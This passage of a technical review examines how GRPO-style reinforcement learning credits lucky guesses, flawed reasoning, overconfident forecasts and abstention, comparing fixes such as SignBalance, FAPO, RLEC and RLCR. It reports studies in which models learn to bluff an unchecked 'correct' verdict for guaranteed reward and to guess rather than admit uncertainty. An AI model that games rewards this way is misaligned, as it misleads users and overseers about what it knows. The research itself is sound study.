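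Telling selection from chance in a real run requires measuring the pressure on each trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring this pressure, and checks it on several training pipelines and models. Geodesic proposes a more direct experiment that gives a model a trait that doesn't affect its reward, varies how many responses show it at the start, and measures how common it is after training. Repeating each run with different random samples would also show how often the first few steps decide the result.

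## When a correct answer comes from a guess or faulty reasoning

GRPO gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound derivation that reaches the same correct answer. Whether training makes guessing more common also depends on the guesses that fail, because those lose credit.

### Where guesses can succeed

Wang and colleagues split the policy's success probability on a prompt into two parts:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

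Here p_r is the probability of reaching the correct answer by reasoning, and p_g is the probability of reaching it another way when reasoning fails. On a question with four options, p_g is about 1/4. If the policy reasons correctly to the answer 20% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and half of its correct responses are lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues call the credit given to such guesses the spurious advantage.

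They expect it to be large in three cases, and multiple choice is the clearest. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a 32-billion-parameter medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions, and warn that such a model can reach the correct option through incorrect reasoning.

Open-ended mathematics problems can also have few plausible answers. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 answers from the MATH training set by form and counted a form as bounded if a random guess of that form would succeed at least 0.5% of the time. By this count, 56% of the problems have bounded answers, including 69% of the easiest problems and 46% of the hardest. The total depends heavily on the cutoff. It includes problems whose answers are whole numbers between −100 and 100 but outside −10 to 10, which make up 23% of the set, although a random guess among 201 numbers succeeds 0.498%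 of the time, just under the cutoff. Without these problems, the bounded share is 33%.

A policy that always answered "2" would score 2.7% on MATH. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of problems. Wang and colleagues give that figure as the score for picking at random among the ten, but a single random pick would be right about 2% of the time. Their table implies that a random guess of the right form would succeed on about 1.5% of all MATH problems. A trained model can do better by guessing from the look of the problem, but its guesses are probably still right far less often than guesses on a four-option question.

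The remaining case is a search agent, which can search several times before it answers. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct response gets the same reward whether its searches were efficient or were aimless or repeated. However, inefficient searching doesn't necessarily mean the agent guessed, and Wang and colleagues don't estimate p_g for search agents.

### Failed guesses count too

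Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much credit a correct response gets. In a group of 16 responses to a four-option question, guessing would produce four correct answers on average. If only one response is correct, it still gets an advantage of +3.87.

The fifteen wrong responses get −0.26 each, which together cancel the correct response's +3.87. If all sixteen responses were guesses, guessing itself would get no net reinforcement, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The update would mainly teach the policy the correct option for that question.

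Guessing can get a positive total advantage within a group only if another behavior gets a negative one. Suppose half of the responses use reasoning and are correct 60% of the time, while the other half are guesses among four options and are correct 25% of the time. In a group with equal numbers of each, the behavior with more correct responses gets the positive total.

| Responses of each kind | Guessing ahead | Tied | Reasoning ahead |
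|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| 4 | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| 8 | 4% | 7% | 89% |

A group of four therefore pushes the policy toward guessing 10% of the time, compared with 4% for a group of 16. The difference comes from the number of responses, not how the trainer groups them. Without division by the standard deviation, splitting 16 responses into four groups of four, each with two responses of each kind, gives the same total push on guessing as keeping them in one group. Across a batch of 128 such prompts, the total push would almost never favor guessing. The push on a particular prompt can still favor guessing by chance, especially if the trainer updates the policy before visiting that prompt again.

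### When guessing wins on average

The average credit for any behavior has a simple form if the marks are right or wrong and the trainer samples responses independently. Let w be the weight that Davis and Recht calculated, the average gap between a response's advantage if it is correct and if it is wrong. Since the average advantage over all responses is zero, a behavior that succeeds with probability a gets an average advantage of

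(a − p) · w

In the example, p is 0.425. With GRPO and groups of four, w is about 1.62, so the average advantage is −0.28 for a guess and +0.28 for a reasoned response. The group size and the division by the standard deviation change w, but w is always positive, so they can't give guesses the higher average advantage when reasoning succeeds more often.

On average, GRPO reinforces guessing over reasoning when reasoning succeeds less often than chance, for example on a trick question where the obvious derivation leads to a wrong option. Suppose reasoning succeeds 15% of the time and guessing 25%. With two responses of each kind, guessing has more correct answers in 33% of groups and reasoning has more in 16%. With eight of each, those shares rise to 58% and 20%. A larger group therefore reinforces guessing more reliably on such a prompt.

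Unlike blind guessing, reasoning may also improve with practice. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a related competition between bluffing and finding evidence. One of its tasks asks whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" always gets a reward of b, because it isn't checked. The answer "buggy" gets r only if it comes with an input that makes the program fail. When the program is buggy, the policy can therefore bluff by answering "correct" for a guaranteed b, or try to find a failing input, which succeeds with probability p. The average update favors bluffing if b is greater than p · r.

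One set of experiments trained small models with groups of eight and without dividing by the standard deviation. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run ended in near-total bluffing if attempts initially had a higher average reward than bluffs. In one logic task, the average reward for an attempt was initially only 95% of the reward for a bluff. Bluffing rose at first, but the success rate of attempts increased from 77% to about 87% during training, and all four runs recovered. Four control runs rewarded attempts at random, whether or not they were valid, with the same initial average, and all four ended in bluffing. When the average reward for an attempt was only 80% of the reward for a bluff, the honest answer died out even with real checking.

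A bluff differs from a lucky guess because it always earns a reward, but the experiment shows that the early average reward doesn't always decide which behavior wins. It also shows a limit of the formula above, which applies only when answers are marked right or wrong. With three reward levels (0, b and r), dividing by the standard deviation can change which behavior the average update favors, depending on group size. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated this effect but didn't use the division in training.

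### SignBalance

SignBalance, Wang and colleagues' remedy, gives every correct response an advantage of +1, however many others in the group are correct. If k of the G responses are correct, each wrong one gets −k/(G − k), so the advantages still add up to zero. With one correct response in a group of 16, that response gets +1 instead of the +3.87 it would get under standard GRPO, and each wrong one gets −0.07 instead of −0.26.

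Both numbers are GRPO's advantages multiplied by √(k/(G − k)). Every response in a group gets the same multiplier, so SignBalance can't favor reasoning over a lucky guess beside it. It only changes how much each prompt counts. The factor on the prompt's update becomes k/G:

| Correct responses of 16 | GRPO: factor on the prompt's update | SignBalance: factor on the prompt's update |
|---|---|---|
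| 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

SignBalance thus weakens updates from prompts the policy rarely solves and strengthens those from prompts it nearly always solves. Wang and colleagues say that the size of SignBalance's credit doesn't depend on the number of correct responses, but this is true only of the credit for correct responses. A lone wrong response in a group of 16 gets a credit of −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO.

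In the main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with groups of 16 and tested it on eight benchmarks. Some of the results, in percent:

| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Math | 65.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| AQuA | 29.5 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-math | 52.9 | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| AMC | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| MATH-500 | 56.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Average of all eight | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.6 |

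SignBalance's largest gain over GRPO is 6.3 points, on SAT-Math. The reported SAT-Math scores for trained models all fit a test of 64 questions, on which GRPO would have answered 42 correctly and SignBalance 46. A gain of four questions could easily be chance. The AQuA result is stronger evidence, because the scores fit a gain of 15 questions on a test of 254, but SignBalance also lost 15 questions on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues attribute that loss to guessing playing only a small role on open-answer problems. This explains why SignBalance wouldn't help there, but not why it scored lower than all seven other training methods in the main comparison.

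SignBalance's average is only 0.3 points higher than DAPO's. DAPO matched or beat SignBalance on the three multiple-choice benchmarks (SAT-Math, AQuA and MMLU-math), although it uses the same advantage formula that Wang and colleagues blame for rewarding guesses. DAPO would have the higher average without AMC, where SignBalance's score fits nine correct answers out of 83 and DAPO's fits six.

Wang and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same benchmarks, which makes small differences less reliable. However, they show that SignBalance scored higher than GRPO for most of training on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, so its advantage there didn't come from one lucky checkpoint.

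One ablation is hard to interpret. It normalizes the correct and wrong responses separately, subtracting each class's own average reward. When rewards depend only on whether the answer is right, every response in a class has the same reward, so this formula gives every response an advantage of zero. Yet the model clearly learned, since its MATH-500 score rose from 48.4% to 55.8%. The code must have done something different from the formula.

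At larger scales, the evidence is even less specific to guessing. With Qwen2.5-3B-Base, SignBalance averaged 43.8% and GRPO 42.8%, and SignBalance also did slightly better on MATH-500. But these benchmarks didn't include SAT-Math, AQuA or MMLU-math, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. For a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SignBalance averaged 37.8% exact matches on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for the best competing method, StepSearch, and 36.0% for Search-R1. StepSearch also rewards individual steps, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advantage formula.

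None of these experiments measured guessing. Wang and colleagues estimated that 53% of the untrained small model's correct answers on AQuA were guesses, but they calculated this from its accuracy, assuming that it guesses uniformly whenever it can't solve a problem. They also give two examples of the reverse of a lucky guess, in which the GRPO-trained model derived the correct result and then chose the wrong letter. In one, it found that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, then picked the option for 121. Training probably didn't teach the model to guess letters, because nearly all MATH problems require the answer itself.

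### Correct answers with flawed steps

A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning rather than a blind guess. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a flawed positive as a response with the correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. They used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to check three models' correct responses to DAPO-Math problems, and it flagged 20% to 40% of them as flawed.

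They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives among its correct responses stayed near 30%. We would expect this from Mroueh's calculation, in which training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, whatever its reasoning.

Ding and colleagues also grouped problems by how often a model solved them, and found that flawed positives were most common on the problems it rarely solved. Rising accuracy should therefore have reduced the share of flawed positives. This makes the constant share more worrying, because it suggests that flawed solutions became more common among problems with the same solve rate, although Ding and colleagues didn't test this directly.

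In a trial run, the researchers marked flawed positives, correct answers reached by guessing or faulty reasoning, as wrong. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with clearly better results on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed positives help early in training and hinder it later. A likely reason for the early benefit is that a flawed positive may be the only correct response in its group. Marking it wrong then leaves every response in the group marked wrong, so the prompt gives no update.

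Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), tries to keep the early benefit. A sound correct response earns +1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong response −1. Before division by the standard deviation, this works as follows in a group of eight:

| Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Average reward | Advantage of a flawed positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

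A correct answer reached by a guess or faulty reasoning gets positive credit when wrong responses outnumber sound ones in its group, and negative credit when the reverse is true. This change happens automatically for each group. In a small group, however, sampling luck can also determine whether the credit is positive or negative.

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find the flaws, because Qwen3-32B was too slow to use during training. They rewarded the judge for a correct verdict and reduced its reward if it identified the wrong step as the error, since a judge that only had to answer yes or no could also succeed by guessing. With FAPO, the share of flawed positives fell, and the trained models did better at nearly every checkpoint on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

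The main weakness of this evidence is that language models supplied the labels. Ding and colleagues found that many judge models count harmless details, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors. Suppose 20% of correct responses are really flawed, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would label 28% of correct responses as flawed. The 30% figure could therefore include many false alarms. FAPO's judge was trained on Qwen3-32B's labels and may repeat that model's mistakes, in which case training would also discourage some sound solutions. The improved scores on other tests are better evidence that the penalty helps, because they depend only on the final answers.

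### Does rewarding answers favor sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers alone already favors sound reasoning. Their theorem assumes that a response with sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α, and one with unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share q of responses is sound and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

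Sound: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

Unsound: −q(α − β)/σ

Setting q = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 gives the earlier example of reasoning and guessing. The theorem assumes a large group, but the formula (a − p) · w shows that the signs are the same at any group size. Small groups make individual updates less reliable but don't change which kind of reasoning the updates favor on average.

But the theorem covers all sound and unsound responses, and doesn't guarantee that flawed positives become rarer among correct answers. Unsound responses lose credit as a class because many of them get the answer wrong, but a flawed positive gets the same positive credit as a sound solution. Its probability falls relative to sound solutions only if the penalties for similar responses with wrong answers make it less likely too. This can happen in a language model because the probabilities of similar responses depend on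 shared parameters, but a shortcut that nearly always reaches the correct answer would rarely be penalized this way. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when it happens to produce correct answers.

To test their claim, they introduced CoT-Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Another language model judged the reasoning in each response several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version DAPO's developers trained from it. With ordinary pass@K, the untrained model caught up with the trained one as K grew, and in some cases passed it. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

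They also repeated DAPO's training and tracked whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, on both easy and hard training problems. After 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reach a less favorable conclusion using two different measures. The first, causal importance, is whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer differed from its probability with the full reasoning. If the two barely differ, the model had in effect settled on the answer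 before writing the reasoning. The second, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning contains enough information for someone else to follow. They removed the answer from the reasoning, gave the remaining text to another model, and checked whether that model gave the same answer with and without seeing the question.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

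| Study | Training | Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO-Math | Correct answers with sound reasoning | Share rose |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math | Correct answers with a flawed step | Share stayed near 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B on 40 separate tasks | Causal importance and sufficiency of reasoning | Fell on 19 and 17 tasks |

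The first two results conflict, because if the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant, so does the share with sound reasoning. The results come from different models and different judges, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible. Having human mathematicians label a common set of responses would help separate a real difference in training from a difference between judges.

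The results from Yu and colleagues are easier to reconcile with the theorem. The credit for sound reasoning is proportional to α − β, so if a model can answer just as well without reasoning, training doesn't push it to reason. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended up low, these models did about as well as the ones trained to reason, with accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason had an 18-point advantage.

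Low causal importance therefore doesn't mean the model guessed, since it may have worked out the answer without writing down the steps. A model can also write a valid derivation for an answer it had already settled on, in which case it would do well on Wen and colleagues' measure and badly on Yu and colleagues'.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning. For eight tasks with very low scores, they first fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked explanations, without the final answers. With 64 examples per task, sufficiency after reinforcement learning was about 0.65, up from less than 0.1 without the examples, and causal importance was about 0.4, up from 0.05. They also tried adding either sufficiency or causal importance to the reward, which generally improved both, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Like FAPO, this approach uses information that a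 right-or-wrong mark leaves out.

### Too much credit or too little

Wang and colleagues argue that a lone correct response gets too much credit, while Yang and colleagues argue that correct responses to hard prompts get too little. Both claims can be true because they compare the credit with different standards.

When the policy only guesses on a four-option question (p = 0.25), a correct response in a mixed group of eight gets an average advantage of +1.52 under GRPO. That is less than the +1.73 it would get in a very large group, so the credit is too small by Yang and colleagues' standard. But every correct response here is a guess and none of the credit reflects reasoning, which makes it too large by Wang and colleagues' standard.

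Among the proposed corrections, Yang and colleagues' HA-DW raises the credit for rare successes while SignBalance lowers it, yet each beat GRPO in its developers' tests. Higher accuracy therefore can't show which way of crediting rare successes is right, and neither correction can detect whether a particular success was lucky.

None of these studies trained the same model with several group sizes and counted its guesses. Wang and colleagues used groups of 16 in all of their mathematics experiments, and Bottman and Oblomkov used groups of eight throughout. Plyusov and colleagues varied the group size from 2 to 32, but they tracked rare correct responses without separating guesses from sound solutions. Researchers could test the effect directly by training a model on multiple-choice questions at several group sizes, keeping the total number of responses the same, and then asking the questions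 again without the options. A model that had learned to guess would lose much more accuracy than one that had learned to solve the questions.

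## Overconfidence, hedging and abstention when the outcome is uncertain

A good forecast of a random event can look bad after a single trial, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time it is checked. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast random events, using the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome as the reward. Standard GRPO made the forecasts extremely overconfident, while other algorithms with the same data and reward did not.

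They compared how well calibrated the algorithms were. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and averaged the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each bin.

### Two forecasting tasks

The first task used synthetic data, so the true probabilities were known. Each of 10,000 questions belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own probability of a "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 1. A table of adjustable scores stood in for the language model, with one score for each combination of a category and a forecast from 1% to 99%. The second task was the gene experiment from the first section, which used data from CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to train Qwen3-4B with four responses per prompt.

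| Algorithm | Synthetic task: calibration error | Synthetic task: accuracy | CRISPR task: calibration error | CRISPR task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 1% for categories with a true chance below one half and 99% for those above. Always forecasting this way gives a calibration error of about 0.24, which matches the measured value. Accuracy is unaffected because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, but likely and nearly certain events now get the same forecast.

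Clipping didn't cause the overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec got almost the same results with one update per round of sampling as with ten, even with very tight clipping. The GRPO figure for the CRISPR task comes from late in training, when the model's reward on held-out data had already been falling for some time. They chose that point to see where the forecasts would end up, and stopping earlier would probably have given a smaller error.

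### Why the division favors the bolder forecast

All the forecasts in a group face the same recorded outcome. In the earlier example of an event with a 60% chance, a 90% forecast scores slightly better than a 60% one if the event happens (−0.11 against −0.51) and much worse if it doesn't (−2.30 against −0.92). In a group of four with two forecasts of each kind, the advantage of a 90% forecast is:

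| Method | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean only | +0.20 | −0.69 | −0.16 |
| Also dividing by the standard deviation | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.20 |

The rewards are further apart when the event doesn't happen, so the standard deviation is also larger, and dividing by it removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong. The update then depends only on which forecast scored better. The 90% forecast scores better six times out of ten, so the average update now favors the overconfident forecast.

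With more than two different forecasts, the division weakens the penalty but doesn't remove it. Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO approximately divides the credit for each outcome by the typical spread of rewards under that outcome. As the forecasts move above 50%, the spread grows for events that don't happen and shrinks for those that do, which weakens the penalty further and makes the forecasts still more extreme. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

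The overconfidence comes from dividing by the standard deviation, not from the small group size. Models trained with RLOO, or with GRPO without the division, were well calibrated with four responses per prompt, and Bereket and Leskovec calculated the bias using groups of 1,000. In the example above, the advantages are the same for any group size, as long as the group is split evenly between the two forecasts.

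However, a small group can make the bias start earlier. If forecasts are initially spread evenly from 1% to 99%, a large group has the same spread of rewards under either outcome, so dividing by that spread adds no bias at first. In a group of two, the forecast with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however close the forecasts are. If the event is more likely than not, the higher forecast usually earns the higher reward, so the average update favors more extreme forecasts from the first step.

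### "I don't know" under right-or-wrong marks

Most RLVR tasks don't ask for a probability, and "I don't know" gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore gets a negative advantage in every group that contains a correct answer.

A guess that succeeds with probability a gets an average credit of (a − p) · w, while abstaining gets −p · w. Guessing is therefore better by a · w, even if a is only 1%. Changing the group size changes w but can't make abstaining the better choice.

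Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. They compare language models to students who bluff on an exam because a blank scores zero. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

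"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) focuses mainly on benchmarks because developers use benchmark scores to choose models and training methods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. RLVR applies the same incentive to guess more directly, since the grades determine each update.

Accuracy scores can favor the less reliable model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. They also had four leading models answer each question twice and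 abstain when the two answers conflicted. This reduced all four models' errors but also their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were correct.

### Expressing doubt and listing several answers

A model can express uncertainty without abstaining by giving an answer and adding that it isn't sure. For any given answer, this remark doesn't change the reward, so on average the update neither encourages nor discourages it, though chance can still make it more or less likely after an update from a small group. Uncertainty does affect the reward when it changes the answer itself. If the model replies "sometime in autumn" to a question about a date, a strict verifier marks it wrong, while a specific guess has some chance of being right.

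A response can also hedge by listing several answers. Suppose a policy's best answer has a 40% chance of being right and its second-best has a 30% chance. If the verifier accepts any response that contains the correct answer, listing both succeeds 70% of the time, so on average GRPO would reinforce lists over single answers. If the verifier requires an exact match, the list always fails. This example doesn't show how often trained models list answers.

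### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy. These figures don't show which part of training caused the drop.

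The firm's overall index does penalize guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, one more guess raises the index on average only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

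### When chance decides whether abstaining gets credit

The simplest way to make abstaining worthwhile is to reward it less than a correct answer and more than a wrong one, with +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong. Abstaining then has a higher average reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

In one small group, though, the credit for abstaining depends on how many of the other responses are correct. In a group of four with one abstention, if one of the other responses is correct and two are wrong, the mean reward is −0.25 and the abstention gets +0.25 before normalization. If two are correct and one is wrong, the mean is +0.25 and the abstention gets −0.25. The same prompt can easily produce both groups.

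Suppose answers to that prompt are right 40% of the time, so the policy should learn to abstain. In groups with exactly one abstention, the share that push it the wrong way is:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that discourage abstaining | 35% | 29% | 21% |

The average credit for abstaining is still positive at all three sizes.

### Choosing the reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with groups of eight to train two models on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options and an added "I don't know". The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the reward for abstaining varied between runs. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The last two columns show the percentages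 of correct, wrong and abstaining responses after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

These results mostly follow from the thresholds. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining gives no reason to abstain, and neither model did. With a reward of 0.3, Granite collapsed into answering "I don't know" to every question. GRPO can't easily undo such a collapse, because when all eight responses are "I don't know", they get the same reward and the policy doesn't change.

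Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with rewards for abstaining. Another explanation is that the two models' starting accuracies were on different sides of some of the thresholds. Without the option to abstain, Granite was right 47% of the time and Qwen 68%. A model that couldn't tell which of its answers were right would do best to abstain on everything once the threshold exceeded its overall accuracy. The last two rewards put the threshold above Granite's accuracy, but none put it above Qwen's. The test set also had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

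Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight would contain an abstention. GRPO had very few abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained on the test, though it solved 66% of the problems.

Jha and colleagues then added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the target answer for a random 30% of examples. After both stages, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. It made fewer errors than the model that never abstained, which got 34% wrong, but it solved far fewer problems (35% against 66%) and was less accurate when it did answer (57% against 66%).

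### Penalties that match a requested confidence

The right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for errors in the question, with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. Answering has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

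Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier attempt to train a model this way with GRPO, produced about the same amount of guessing at every confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace much of this failure to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as abstentions and wrong answers, the advantages depend only on how many there are of each, so a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Most groups in their experiments had only one or two kinds of outcome, and the share containing correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions fell further during training.

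Group size matters here, because a small group is less likely to contain all three outcomes. Consider a penalty of 3, which should make the policy abstain when its chance of being right is below 75%. In groups with exactly one abstention, the average advantage of abstaining is positive below these chances of being right:

| Group size | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
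| 4 | 75% | 60% |
| 8 | 75% | 67% |
| Very large | 75% | 75% |

With a group of two, the threshold is 50% whatever the penalty, because the abstention is compared with one answer and its normalized advantage is either +1 or −1. For this penalty, standard GRPO with small groups therefore trains the policy to answer too often, even when updates are averaged over many groups. Larger groups reduce this error, and skipping the division by the group's standard deviation removes it.

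RLEC, the method He and colleagues propose, drops the division. Without it, though, the penalties for high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards for those targets. For a target of 0.9, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −9 for a wrong one at the start of training, and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The ratio between the two rewards stays the same, so the best decision doesn't change.

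They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with varying targets on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model again behaved almost the same at every target. Dropping the division wasn't enough on its own, because the model also failed to distinguish the targets during training when the rewards were fully scaled down from the start.

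Even with RLEC, the model's 81% accuracy is well short of the requested 90%. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. It averaged 38 percentage points on a version of SimpleQA where the model could correctly answer under 5% of the questions, while there was no shortfall on grade-school mathematics. The model can therefore adjust how often it abstains without reliably identifying which facts it lacks. Still, the training didn't noticeably reduce its ability to answer. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

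### Rewarding a stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

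For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of exactly p. That maximum is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right still gets a higher reward. The second term alone wouldn't ensure this, because an answer that is certain to be wrong would get a perfect score of 0 if stated with zero confidence, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.25 if stated with 50% confidence.

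One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The study also trained the model separately on mathematics problems.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: calibration error |
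|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong marks | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement came mostly from the reward. Asking the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told not to write an analysis.

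Damani and colleagues say that ordinary training, which only marks answers right or wrong, harms calibration. Their claim holds for kinds of questions the model wasn't trained on. After training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error on six other datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46 with right-or-wrong marks and fell to 0.21 with RLCR. But on the tasks the model was trained on, ordinary training reduced calibration error. On HotpotQA the error fell to 0.37, which is exactly the share of questions the model got wrong, so it was probably stating nearly 100% confidence every time. In that case, its calibration improved only because its accuracy did.

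The RLCR experiments used groups of 32 and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so they don't show how RLCR would do with standard GRPO. When all the responses in a group give the same answer, they are all correct or all wrong, like the forecasts in the CRISPR task. Dividing by the standard deviation could then favor overconfidence in the same way.

### Rewards that invite deliberate errors

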